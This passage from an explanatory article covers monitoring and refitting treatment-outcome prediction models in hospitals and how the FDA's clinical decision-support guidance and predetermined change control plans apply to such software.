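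A new guideline, a drug shortage or a different group of patients can also move the boundary. The team can detect this by counting each month how many patients in each group of the published region received each treatment. In the hospital example, a quarter of younger patients with impaired kidneys used to get the drug. If only four of the next 50 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a count that low would occur about 0.2 percent of the time if the rate were still a quarter. The team should also track the answer rate, the share of patients unlike the earlier records, and how accurate the predictions are for the treatment each patient received. A fall in that accuracy can mean that outcomes have changed.

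A fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when to refit the model. If treatment patterns or outcomes change in one group, the team should immediately stop giving predictions for that group and investigate. If the only change is that doctors have begun to follow the system's advice, the old comparison between treatments may still be valid, and an automatic refit could make the system worse. Extending the supported region calls for more caution than shrinking it. The team must first have enough new patients under each treatment and repeat the hidden-region test.

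### What American regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software a 2016 law exempts. According to the version issued on 29 January 2026, exempt software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
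2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables them to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion is most closely connected with the limits of valid use. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explaining in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A summary by the CITI Program also lists whether the data represent the intended population, the known limitations, and any missing or unusual inputs for the individual patient. A published description of the supported region would provide much of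 this information, and a message explaining an abstention would provide some of it for the individual patient.

The four criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance on meeting them is not binding, and "should" in the guidance means recommended rather than required. The criteria determine only whether software is exempt. Software that fails any of them is a device, and this guidance doesn't cover the other requirements for devices.

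Software that makes urgent predictions is harder to exempt from FDA regulation. In one of the FDA's examples, the agency would not focus enforcement on software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the software predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. A system that recommends sepsis treatment every few hours would probably be regulated too.

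Under the guidance, software fails the third criterion if it gives a specific treatment output or directive, though the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Counterfactual predictions are most useful when several treatments are reasonable. Showing the predicted outcome and the number of similar patients for each option may therefore fit the exemption better than naming a single treatment, and also gives the doctor more to check.

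When the software is a medical device, a predetermined change control plan can cover refitting. Such a plan lets the manufacturer update an AI-enabled device without a new marketing application for each covered change, under final guidance described in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must remain safe and effective, and that plans include requirements for performance and for labelling or notification.

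A team could specify in a plan which data a refit will use, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn that the supported region has changed. Adding a group on which the system previously abstained is a bigger change than updating predictions for existing groups, so the team should ask the FDA whether the plan covers the addition before releasing the new version.
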